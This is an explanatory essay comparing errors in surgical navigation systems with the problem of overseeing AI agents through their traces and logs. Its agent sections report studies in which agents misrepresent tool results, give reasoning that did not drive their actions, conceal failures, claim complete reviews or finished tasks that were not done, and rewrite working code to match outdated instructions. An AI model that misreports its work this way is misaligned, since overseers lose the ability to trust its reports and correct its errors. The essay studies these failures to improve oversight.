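# What erroneous surgical navigation teaches about human oversight of AI agents

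## How surgical navigation goes wrong, and how it compares with supervising an AI agent

Surgical navigation shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside a patient. A computer tracks the instrument and draws its position on a scan, usually one made before the operation, so that a surgeon working through a nostril or a small hole in the skull can follow a tip that nobody can see directly. The drawn position can be wrong and still look as precise as a correct one. People who supervise AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer, may have a similar problem. They follow the work mostly through summaries and logs, which can differ from what the agent did.

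### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System guides ear, nose and throat surgeons. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, had sold it for about three years when the company announced in 2021 that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These include injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for instruments that were inside a patient's head.

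One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after alleged damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued in Texas. A lawyer in one of the suits told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not verify this because a protective order covers the records. The other suit alleges that Acclarent wanted machine learning as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify that either.

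Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still pending when Reuters published in February 2026. It says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury. TruDi remains on the market, and Integra LifeSciences (2026) listed it among the products it would show at a surgeons' congress that October.

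Whatever the truth about the device, Integra has a point about the reports. They come from an FDA database called MAUDE, and FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to measure how often something happens or whether it has become more frequent. The rise from eight reports before to at least a hundred after therefore doesn't show that events became twelve times as frequent. Hospitals and companies under-report, a report can be filed without anyone verifying that the device caused the event, and the database does not record how often surgeons use a device. If many more surgeons took up TruDi after 2021, the count would have risen with no change in the machine. The periods also differ, about three years against about four, and FDA sometimes gets several reports of one incident. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*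 says that the number of reports, taken alone, cannot even settle whether a problem exists. Under-reporting could equally mean that the true number of injuries is higher.

The FDA has had this difficulty with navigation equipment before. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, described an FDA review of 196 reports about a Medtronic system, including two reports of deaths. Both deaths followed operations in which surgeons used other companies' instruments that the FDA had not cleared for use with that system. The reports had too little detail for the agency to tell whether, or how much, those instruments had contributed.

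The TruDi reports also prove little about machine learning. By Acclarent's description, the machine learning plans routes. It identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. The alleged errors concern where the instrument was, which is a matter of tracking and alignment, so even a fully confirmed report of a wrong position would leave open which part of the system had failed. If the reports are accurate, they describe a failure that surgeons already knew from older systems.

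### From scan to screen

Surgical navigation starts with a computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, which gives the computer a three-dimensional picture of the patient with its own coordinates. The patient's position in the operating room has different coordinates, and every later step depends on matching the two sets.

To match the scan to the patient's body, the surgeon needs points that can be found on both, called fiducials. They may be natural landmarks such as the bridge of the nose, markers stuck to the skin, a splint that fits over the teeth, or small markers in the bone. *Image-guided surgery and medical robotics in the cranial area* (Widmann, 2007) ranks bone markers as the most accurate but also the most unpleasant for the patient. Skin markers are more accurate than surface landmarks, but someone must attach them before the scan and keep them in place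 until the operation, and they shift when the skin moves. Some systems use a laser instead of markers, sweeping it over the face to collect up to 300,000 surface points.

Registration computes how to line up the two sets of points. The simplest version treats the head as rigid and looks for one rotation, R, and one shift, t, such that a point p on the patient lands at Rp + t on the scan. Every measurement is slightly off, so no R and t will make all the fiducials coincide, and the software picks the pair that minimizes the sum of squared distances between matching points. The mismatch that remains at the fiducials is called the fiducial registration error (FRE). It differs from the target registration error (TRE), which is the error at the place where the surgeon is working. The arrangement of the fiducials matters as well as their number. Widmann advises against placing them nearly in a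 line, recommends keeping their centre as close as possible to the target, and finds little benefit in using more than five or six.

The system next tracks the instrument and the patient. An optical system uses a camera to follow at least three infrared lights or reflectors on the instrument and another set fixed to the patient, with a technical accuracy of 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres. An electromagnetic system needs no clear line of sight, which helps inside a nose, but metal objects and stray magnetic fields can throw its readings off by as much as 4 millimetres. TruDi is electromagnetic. According to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device records, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. A separate tracker goes on the patient.

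Finally, the software uses the same R and t to convert the tip's position and marks the result on slices of the scan, updating the marker as the surgeon's hand moves. The anatomy on the screen usually comes from the earlier scan, and only the marker is current, but its movement makes it easy to mistake the display for a live view of the patient. An error in R or t affects every position the system shows.

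### Three kinds of error

The alignment may be wrong from the start. A skin marker can shift between the scan and the operation, the operator can touch a spot slightly to one side of the right one, or the facial muscles can be tenser than they were during the scan. Automatic alignment can also be inaccurate, as it was in Medtronic's StealthStation software for deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which surgeons place electrodes deep inside the brain. In August 2019 the company wrote to all affected customers about inaccuracies that FDA (2020) attributed to undetected patient motion. According to an archived FDA notice, Medtronic told them to assess accuracy after the automatic registration and before navigating.

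An alignment can also become stale, meaning that it was correct when the system recorded it but no longer is. The problem is usually the tracker on the patient, because the system treats any movement of the tracker as movement of the head. If an assistant's elbow pushes the tracker 5 millimetres along the skull, the software computes that the whole head has moved 5 millimetres, and every later position is off by that much. A twist can be worse, because the error grows with distance. A tracker that turns by 2 degrees misplaces a target 10 centimetres away by about 3.5 millimetres. FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) says that the system "cannot immediately detect movement of the patient reference relative to the tracked anatomy". The tracker may also stay in place while the tissue moves, as when the brain shifts after the surgeon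 opens the skull.

The display can also mislead the surgeon when it shows the instrument's position accurately. If the surgeon marks the wrong point as the target, the software may draw a faultless route to it. Or the scan may be a kind that does not show the structure that matters, which is one reason the FDA advises choosing imaging that contains the information the operation needs. Touching a known landmark with the tip of the instrument can expose an alignment that is wrong or out of date, but it will not reveal a wrong target, because the instrument still lines up with the landmark on the screen.

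Real faults do not always fit the scheme. In November 2021, Medtronic sent out correction notices because the depth gauge in its brain-biopsy software could get out of sync with the rest of the screen and show the wrong needle position, according to an FDA recall record that lists software design as the cause. This could happen even when the scan, registration and tracking were all correct, and a surgeon who looked only at the gauge would have had no sign of the mismatch.

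### How often navigation fails, and why surgeons keep it

Injury reports don't give the total number of operations, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, but one older study does. In *Error Analysis in Cranial Neuronavigation* (2002), Spetzger, Hubbe and colleagues reviewed 874 image-guided operations on the head over ten years, using one mechanical-arm system and two infrared ones. They counted 108 failures (12.4%). They divided the causes into "machine made errors", where hardware or software failed, and "man made errors", which came mostly from inadequate handling of the system, and concluded that the human interface played the main role.

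The 12.4% figure is a rate of navigation failure, not of injury. It also comes from 1990s equipment. Widmann wrote in 2007 that bulky mechanical arms had generally given way to optical and electromagnetic tracking, so the figure can't be taken as the failure rate of a system on sale today.

The division between machine and human has probably held up better than the percentage, although the two overlap. Spetzger and colleagues themselves trace many of the pitfalls to a complex man-machine interface. If a surgeon misses a step in a confusing set-up procedure, one analyst will record a handling error and another a design fault, so blaming the operator does not clear the machine's designer. The FDA lists mistakes in set-up and use under system complexity, alongside faults in software and hardware, unsuitable instruments, moving anatomy, poor registration and poor images.

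FDA's *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), a short alert, linked navigation errors to deaths, life-threatening injuries, and operations that surgeons had to prolong or abandon. In the full communication, the FDA judged that the benefits still outweigh the risks when properly trained surgeons use these systems on suitable patients, and it found no system riskier than the others. This is the regulator's judgement, not the result of a trial comparing operations with and without navigation.

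Surgeons use navigation because without it they must transfer the plan from the scan to the patient by spatial sense and experience, in places where a nerve, an eye or a major artery may be very close. Navigation helps them find tumours and foreign bodies, take biopsies and work at the base of the skull. Spetzger and colleagues, who counted the 108 failures, still held that it makes neurosurgery more precise and less traumatic. They expected it to remain in use, and it has. The useful question is therefore how to supervise a navigation system that is usually right. Most of the FDA's 2017 advice addressed that question, including an instruction to stop relying on the system if it still appears inaccurate after troubleshooting.

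### Agents, traces and overseers

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Asked for a travel plan, a chatbot returns text, while an agent might search for flights, fill in the forms and pay. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's errors, and is often also the user who set the task. The trace is the record of its work that the agent shows the overseer: its plans, actions, passages of reasoning, tool results, and summaries of these.

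*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on other people's studies, argues that this double role causes much of the trouble. The user wants the job done but also has to approve actions, judge their accuracy and foresee their possible consequences, while the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can properly read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they are approving. The paper also argues that checking only the finished product does not solve the problem, because it misses errors made along the way, such as the agent silently editing or deleting a file.

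The trace can also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents invented tools that do not exist or misrepresented what a real tool had returned. In other studies they cite, agents stated reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and concealed failures in their reports.

The three kinds of navigation error carry over fairly well to AI agents. An agent updating a company's price list might open last year's copy of the file and treat it as current, so that its alignment is wrong from the start. It might read the right file, miss a colleague's later correction, and overwrite that correction because its stored version is out of date. Or its trace might correctly show that every price has gone up by 5%, when the manager wanted to raise only the wholesale prices. An overseer reading the trace would notice the first two errors only if it showed which copy the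 agent had opened or when the agent had last read the file.

The table below gives the full comparison. Its second row covers the world model, the record of the outside world that a system works from.

| Surgical navigation | Agent work | The supposed likeness |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | The files, websites and accounts that the agent acts on | The thing that can suffer harm, and whose actual state decides whether the work is right |
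| The registered scan | The agent's stored observations and assumptions | A world model that may have been wrong at the start or may have gone stale |
| The navigation screen | The trace | What the person in charge looks at |
| The surgeon | The overseer | The person who has to notice the error and correct it |

The surgical evidence cannot confirm this hypothesis, because none of it involved an agent. If the likeness is real, overseers who open the files themselves should catch errors that overseers who read only the trace will miss, and an agent's own signs of success should not reliably show whether it did the job. Studies of people supervising agents could disprove either prediction.

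Some rows look weaker than others. A navigation system computes its marker from measured positions by fixed geometry, whereas a language model writes much of the trace. The last row is weaker still, because the surgeon holds the instrument and feels the tissue, while an overseer mostly watches. A surgical robot may be a closer match for an agent. Cho (2026) observes in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that surgeons often notice a slight misalignment and compensate for it from experience, while current robots typically carry out the plan without any independent check that the registration is valid. An undetected registration error then results in a misplaced implant. The people in the room are still legally and ethically responsible.

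Research on automation describes two problems that can affect human supervisors, automation bias and the loss of situation awareness. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. A surgeon shows it by trusting the marker on the screen when the bone in front of the instrument looks wrong. Someone overseeing an AI agent shows it by approving a change because the agent reported success in its summary, without clicking through to the changed file. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of the current state of the work and of what is likely to happen next. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it declines as people move from doing a task to watching a system do it, leaving them least prepared when they have to step in.

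Automation bias and loss of situation awareness often occur together, but they are different failings. After forty requests for approval, even an overseer who thoroughly distrusts an agent can lose track of which files it has changed. If the lawyer's account of the TruDi operation is accurate, the surgeon did not know he was close to a carotid artery, which would be a loss of situation awareness. Whether automation bias contributed depends on what other evidence he had at the time, and nobody outside the case can yet tell.

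## Checking that the display still matches the world

### How the brain moves away from the scan

Brain shift is the movement of the brain inside the skull during an operation. It makes even a registration that was excellent at the first cut outdated. Bayer, Maier and colleagues (2017), in *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery*, reviewed 126 papers on the subject and rated it the largest source of error when surgeons navigate through an opened skull.

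Cutting the dura mater, the tough lining between skull and brain, releases the pressure inside the skull and lets the fluid around the brain escape. The brain may then sink away from the opening or bulge into it. Retractors push it, drugs can change its volume, and removing a tumour shifts the tissue around it. Gravity doesn't reliably predict the direction of movement. In one study that Bayer and colleagues reviewed, the main direction of shift differed from that of gravity by 60 degrees on average and by as much as 88 degrees, which is almost perpendicular.

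Opening the dura has moved the brain by up to 10 millimetres in some studies and 13.4 in another. The brain then keeps moving slowly, and the displacement can reach 23.8 millimetres after the surgeon has removed tissue. Average shifts are smaller. The systematic review *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* gives averages of 4.6 millimetres at the surface after the dura is open and 5.1 millimetres at the deep edge of the tumour, but both are still more than ten times the technical error of an optical tracker.

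The tracker cannot detect any of this, because it follows the head and the head has not moved. The software keeps applying the original R and t, so the screen still shows the tissue where it was on the day of the scan, and the picture is as sharp as before. If the deep edge of a tumour has sunk by 5 millimetres, a surgeon who brings the marker to the edge on the screen will stop 5 millimetres short and may leave tumour behind. If the edge has risen by 5 millimetres, the same movement will cut into healthy brain.

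### Landmarks, new images and re-registration

Touching a known landmark is the easiest check, since it needs only the tracked pointer and a few seconds. However, it tests only one spot, and the error varies across the head. In *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy*, Furuse, Ikeda and colleagues (2023) stuck four markers on the heads of 55 patients and measured how far each one lay from its position on the screen. The team had registered the scan by tracing the forehead and the root of the nose. In patients lying on their side, the median error was 6 millimetres at the forehead but about 9 behind the ear on the side of the operation. A surgeon who checks only the bridge of the nose is therefore testing near where the fit is likely to be best. Some of the measured error comes from the skin sliding when staff turn the patient, so the figures don't translate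 directly into errors in the brain.

A more basic problem with using the nose and ears as landmarks is that they don't move with the brain. Once the dura is open, the pointer's position on the screen can be exactly right at the nose while the tissue under the surgeon's hands is a centimetre out of place. Detecting brain shift requires a landmark on the brain itself. *Importance of Veins for Neurosurgery as Landmarks Against Brain Shifting Phenomenon* and *Post Mortem Validation of MRI-Identified Veins* both suggest using the veins on its surface, which the surgeon can see both directly and on a suitable MRI scan. The veins show how the surface has moved, but they are a much poorer guide to the deep edge of a tumour.

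New imaging can show the deep tissue too. Bayer and colleagues report that updating the navigation system with MRI during the operation seems to be the most reliable correction, but it is cumbersome. In an early arrangement in Heidelberg, surgeons operated in an ordinary theatre and periodically used a scanner in an adjoining room shielded against radio waves. Ultrasound is much cheaper and can produce a set of images at the operating table in about five minutes. Its poorer images long kept it out of common use in neurosurgery, although three-dimensional ultrasound has revived interest. Both kinds of image start becoming outdated as soon as the surgeon resumes work.

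Re-registration means computing the alignment again. When Furuse and colleagues took a new CT scan with the patient already in position and registered to that scan, the error behind the ear fell from about 9 millimetres to 3.8. This requires a CT scanner in the theatre, which most hospitals do not use for this purpose. Re-registering to the old scan does not correct brain shift, because the skull has not moved and the computation will give roughly the same R and t. The software would have to bend the old images to match new ones. *Serial FEM/XFEM-Based Update of Preoperative Brain Images Using Intraoperative MRI* describes one way to do this, but for two patients and with all the computing done off-line.

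Other soft organs cause the same problem. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* (de Groot, Lustig and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used landmarks to lay a hologram over children's kidney tumours. The method performed poorly because the landmarks were hard to register in a small abdomen and the kidney changes shape.

### When an agent's observations go out of date

An AI agent also works from information captured earlier. When it opens a file, the software copies the contents into the agent's context, the text that the language model receives at every step, and that copy stays the same even if the file changes. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call the copy stale once rereading the file would return something different. In their example, an agent reads that a shop ships free on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold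 to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

The experiment tested three models on 40 questions whose answers lay in a folder of documents. The agent first read a document containing a false fact, and the test software then immediately restored the true text. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. When nothing changed, all three answered all 40 correctly. Adding a notice that the file had been modified raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31, correcting fewer than half of each model's errors. This is a little like telling a surgeon that the brain has shifted without providing a new image. All three models scored 40 with software that linked each observation to its source, watched the source, and replaced or removed the old text when the source changed. The experiment forced a relevant change into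 every task, so it measures what happens after a change but not how often changes occur.

An agent's information can also be only partly out of date. Coding agents often query an index that combines several stores of facts about a program, which may update at different times. The agent might receive the new version of a function with an old list of the places that use it. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) argues that this mixture is worse than information that is all old, because the most visible parts reflect the latest edit and make the rest look current. An overseer who sees yesterday's change in the trace may reasonably but wrongly assume that everything around it is up to date.

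Agents are not good at judging when to look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built conversations in 76 settings, from archives that hardly change to stock prices that change by the second, and varied how much time passed before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should look the answer up again or rely on what it had. None of the 18 models scored above 65% for matching these judgements, where guessing scores 50%, even with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps mostly made the models look things up more often, whether or not they needed to. Those models are now old, but *AdaExploreBench* (2026), which includes newer ones, found that in 36.3% of eligible episodes agents gave the same assessment of how their environment worked before and after it had changed. For GPT-6-Luna the figure was 65.6%.

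Reading the current source may not be enough, because an agent also needs a rule for which source to follow when two conflict. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small programming projects in which the written instructions described one convention and the working code used another, as happens when a team changes its code but forgets to update the instructions. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, followed the outdated instructions in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the instructions. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those. The agents had up-to-date information but gave it less weight, probably because models learn to put instructions above anything they read through a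 tool. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code where the two disagreed raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

### Actions recorded as done

The trace can also be wrong about the agent's own actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, observed twelve people using a browser agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI can show the browser alongside the log, so the evidence was available.

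The missing item had never reached the cart, so the log entry was false from the moment the agent wrote it rather than strictly stale. As with a stale entry, the remedy is for someone to open the cart.

This is one incident in a small study, but larger tests have produced the same failure on purpose. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, gave six browser agents 519 tasks on copies of everyday websites, once on the normal site and once on a version with an added fault. In 504 of the faulty runs, the site reported success but saved nothing, and the agents failed 70% of them. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an item, saw the false confirmation and declared the task finished without opening the order's status page. Across all kinds of fault, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had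 failed, depending on the model.

Those percentages are not ordinary error rates, because the researchers chose faults that would block the usual route and the agents also failed many tasks on the normal sites. Comparing the agents with people is more informative. On a subset of 140 tasks, the faults lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points, from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the six agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set. Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should re-read the relevant state of the website before declaring a task finished.

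Agents also report unfinished work as complete when nobody has tampered with anything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing folders of files that fit comfortably in their context. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

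*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages in simulated customer service with the company's database. In 45% of failed conversations about flights and 47% of those about retail orders, the agent ended by claiming a change that had not happened. That comes to about one in ten of all conversations. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result, the agent did this in only 3% of failed conversations. Checking by the customer may explain the difference, but Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

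Sometimes the agent does the work, but in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a branch, or separate line of versions, that the request under review did not use, so the reviewers' copy was unchanged. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent wrote a good briefing but saved the appointments in a calendar file instead of creating them in the user's calendar. Someone who checked only whether the tests had passed or a file existed would have missed these errors.

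Models differ in how often they judge their own results correctly, and these rates will change. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which had agents control a robot arm by writing code, found that OpenAI's Astra ended its attempts with a correct assessment of the outcome more often than two set-ups of Anthropic's Opus, including on attempts that had failed. An overseer with a more accurate agent can recheck less often, but still has to choose when to do so.

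### When to look again

Surgeons can partly tell when they need a new image, because they cause most of the events that move the brain. *Serial FEM/XFEM-Based Update* used five scans of each patient: one before the skull was opened, one after the team had opened the skull and dura, and one after each of three rounds of cutting. This schedule misses some of the slow movement between events, but it provides a new image after each major event. An AI agent's overseer gets no such cue when a colleague edits a shared file.

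The risk that an observation is stale depends on its age and on how fast things change. Suppose, for illustration, that relevant changes to a file occur at random at an average rate of λ = 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. The chance of no change in t hours is e^(−λt), so an observation t hours old is stale with probability 1 − e^(−λt). After three hours this is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If an agent relies on three-hour-old observations of ten such files, each changing independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one is stale.

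The formula assumes a steady rate and ignores changes that someone later reverses. Edits cluster in working hours and before deadlines, and few people know the rate for their own files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that the rate of change and the consequences of an error can guide a local policy on how often to recheck, but finds that they do not yield a specific interval backed by evidence.

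The same invented numbers show why a fixed interval is a poor choice anyway. An agent that re-reads the file every half hour does so six times in three hours. If it makes a payment at an arbitrary moment, its latest reading will be fifteen minutes old on average, with about a 2.5% chance of being stale. A single reading one minute before the payment reduces that chance to about 0.2%. The risk depends on how old the reading is when the agent acts on it, so in agent work it is better to tie the recheck to the next consequential action, meaning one that costs money, reaches other people or is hard to undo. The overseer can usually anticipate such an action, unlike a colleague's edit.

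Requests for approval also go out of date. If an agent asks permission to make a payment and the overseer answers two hours later, there is an 18% chance, on the same assumptions, that the facts in the request are already out of date by then.

The contrast with surgery is only partial, because software can sometimes watch a file or an account and report changes, as Liu and colleagues' system did. An overseer who has such monitoring should use it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that these systems miss events, so they shorten the period of risk without removing it. Re-reading everything before every step would be safer still, but it takes time and fills the context with duplicates. In one set of coding runs, *CORVUS* (2026) found that 26% of file readings (834 of 3,207) were already repeats.

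### A procedure for rechecking

An overseer can turn these findings into a routine for consequential actions. The routine is an inference from the studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

1. Before the action, write down the few facts that would change the decision if they were false. For a purchase these are the items, the quantities, the total, the delivery address and the account that pays. Facts that hardly ever change can stay off the list.

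2. Read each fact where the action will take effect. That means the cart and not the log, the file in the shared folder and not the passage quoted in the conversation, the branch that the reviewers will see and not the one the agent mentions. Reload the page, since an open browser tab can be stale too. If the agent does the reading, ask it to show the page itself, because an independent check needs evidence that does not pass through the agent's own account.

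3. Read the facts together, and compare version numbers or times of last change where they exist. If two sources disagree, decide which one governs and tell the agent so explicitly. A notice that something has changed is not enough.

4. Do this as the last thing before the action. Repeat it if the approval has been waiting, if another person or agent has been working on the same material, or if the agent is resuming an interrupted task. In *ClawForge* (2026), agents that resumed a half-finished job without inspecting what already existed tended to create the same task and calendar event again.

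5. After the action, reload the source and look for the effect: the order in the account's history, the appointment in the calendar, the new price in the shared file. A success message does not count. If the effect is missing or nobody can read the source, mark the action as unconfirmed, and find out what happened before letting the agent try again, since a second attempt at a payment that did go through will charge the customer twice.

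## Judging accuracy figures and other signs of confidence

Surgeons and overseers of AI agents don't have time to recheck every fact, so they also rely on signs that the system is working. After registration, a navigation system typically displays an error in millimetres, down to tenths or hundredths. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) quotes the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett, who found "something particularly seductive" in such figures. An agent's overseer sees passing tests, a stated confidence or a tidy plan. These are all proxy confidence signals, used in place of correctness because correctness is harder to measure. Their value depends on how closely they track correctness, which can be worked out mathematically for the figure in millimetres.

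### What the figure in millimetres measures

Errors in registration begin with the fiducial localization error (FLE), the distance between a fiducial's true position and the position the team or the software recorded for it. Some of it comes from blurred scans and from pointers that touch a marker slightly off-centre.

The figure on the screen is commonly the FRE, the root mean square distance remaining between the fiducials and their matching points on the scan. The TRE is the error at the surgeon's target. If the target lies at p on the patient and at q on the scan, the TRE is the length of Rp + t − q. Bardosi and Freysinger (2016) point out in *Estimating FLE_image distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* that the TRE can be measured directly only at known fiducials or landmarks. It therefore cannot be measured directly at a tumour deep in the brain.

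Two formulas give the average size of these errors. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived the one for the TRE, and the course notes in MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics* set out both:

FRE² = (1 − 2/N) · FLE²

TRE² = (FLE²/N) · (1 + ⅓ · (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

Each squared error is an average over many registrations with the same system and fiducial arrangement. N is the number of fiducials. The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 refer to the principal axes of the arrangement, three perpendicular lines through its centre that follow the directions in which the fiducials spread most and least. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the root mean square distance of the fiducials from it. The TRE formula is an approximation that works when the FLE is small compared with the fiducials'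 spread.

The term 1 − 2/N comes from counting the parts of the error that the fit can cancel. N fiducials have 3N coordinates, each with its own error. The software adjusts six quantities, three for the rotation and three for the shift, to cancel as much of the mismatch as possible. This leaves 3N − 6 of the 3N parts of the error visible in the FRE, and (3N − 6)/3N is 1 − 2/N. The six parts that the fit absorbed remain as errors in R and t, which displace every position inside the patient's head and so produce the TRE.

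Suppose the FLE is 2 millimetres, the fiducials have a spread f of 40 millimetres about each axis, and the target lies on one axis, 80 millimetres from their centre. Its distance d is then 0 from that axis and 80 millimetres from each of the other two, so the large bracket comes to 1 + ⅓ · (0 + 4 + 4), or about 3.67. With five fiducials, the FRE is √(0.6 × 4) = 1.55 millimetres and the TRE is √(0.8 × 3.67) = 1.71 millimetres. If the surgeon drops one fiducial and the spread stays the same, the FRE improves to 1.41 millimetres but the TRE worsens to 1.91.

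| Fiducials | FRE (mm) | TRE at the centre of the fiducials (mm) | TRE 80 mm away (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

A team that relied on the FRE would choose four fiducials over twenty and more than double its error at the target. The table also shows that the same FRE can accompany very different errors in different parts of the head. With five fiducials, the error is 0.89 millimetres at their centre and, by the same formula, 2.37 millimetres at a point 120 millimetres away.

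Some systems have encouraged surgeons to drop fiducials. Fitzpatrick shows a StealthStation screen that marks the worst-fitting fiducial as "Marginal" with an asterisk, which he reads as a hint to remove it. He had no proof that removing it does harm, but when he did so in simulations, the average FRE fell and the average TRE rose. In 1998, Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found that registration is generally least accurate near the fiducials that fit best. A fiducial far from the others strongly affects the rotation, so the software fits it well even when its recorded position is inaccurate.

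### Why a lower figure is no reassurance

These formulas describe averages, but a surgeon has one figure for one patient. If the FRE is usually 1.6 millimetres and today it is 1.1, the lower figure is no evidence that today's registration is more accurate than usual. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proves that, to a first approximation, the FRE and TRE are statistically independent from case to case. Fitzpatrick also checked the result with simulations that did not use the approximation. In one simulation of 100,000 registrations, with four fiducials on top of the head and a target near the base of the skull, the correlation was 0.004. The proof covers every measure of how well the fiducials fit, so a different calculation from the same mismatches would not help. He advised surgeons to stop using such measures to judge an individual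 patient's registration.

The proof assumes a given system with a fixed level of FLE and normally distributed localization errors. The fixed level matters because a careless team will tend to have both larger FRE and larger TRE than a careful one. If someone pools the two teams' registrations, FRE and TRE will be correlated across the pool, even though they are not correlated within either team's cases. Fitzpatrick suggests that this may be why people believe FRE and TRE are linked.

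For the same reason, a very large FRE is worth heeding. It suggests that error is above its usual level because a fiducial has moved or the system is broken. Fitzpatrick compares the FRE to a sentinel, because an unusually high value is a warning but an unusually low one is no more reassuring than an ordinary one.

The fiducial registration error (FRE) does not warn of every error. If the scalp slides and carries every skin marker 3 millimetres to the left, the markers stay the same distance apart. The software can then match them as closely as before by shifting its image of the whole head 3 millimetres. The FRE does not change, but every position inside the skull is wrong by 3 millimetres.

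Real localization errors do not quite meet the assumptions. Bardosi and Freysinger asked ten people to mark nine screws ten times each in a simulated CT scan, where the true positions were known. The errors failed tests for a normal distribution, and individuals had systematic biases. That makes the formulas less exact, but it is no reason to go back to trusting the FRE, which cannot detect a bias that moves every fiducial the same way. *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration* (Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick, 2010) extended the predictions to errors that vary with the fiducial and the direction. In *Point-based rigid registration*, West and Fitzpatrick (2000) found that the simpler theory already predicted the errors in clinical data well. By contrast, Shamir and Joskowicz (2009) note in *Worst-case analysis of target localization errors in fiducial-based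 rigid body registration* that large differences between the FRE and the TRE have turned up in the clinic.

An average FRE can legitimately be used to predict the typical error at a given target. If a hospital sets up its system many times with five fiducials and the mean FRE² is 2.4, the formula gives an FLE² of 2.4 × 5/3 = 4, which the hospital can put into the TRE formula. The resulting prediction reflects the equipment and the arrangement of the fiducials. Today's FRE adds nothing to that prediction unless the FRE is alarmingly large.

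### Tests that pass and defects that remain

An agent's tests resemble fiducials in that the agent can revise its code until they pass, much as the software adjusts R and t until the fiducials line up. A pass then shows that the code fits the tests, which may not cover the requirement that matters. However, no theorem shows that passing tests is independent of correctness, and a pass usually does make the code more likely to be right. The danger is that the overseer assumes a pass also covers requirements that nobody tested.

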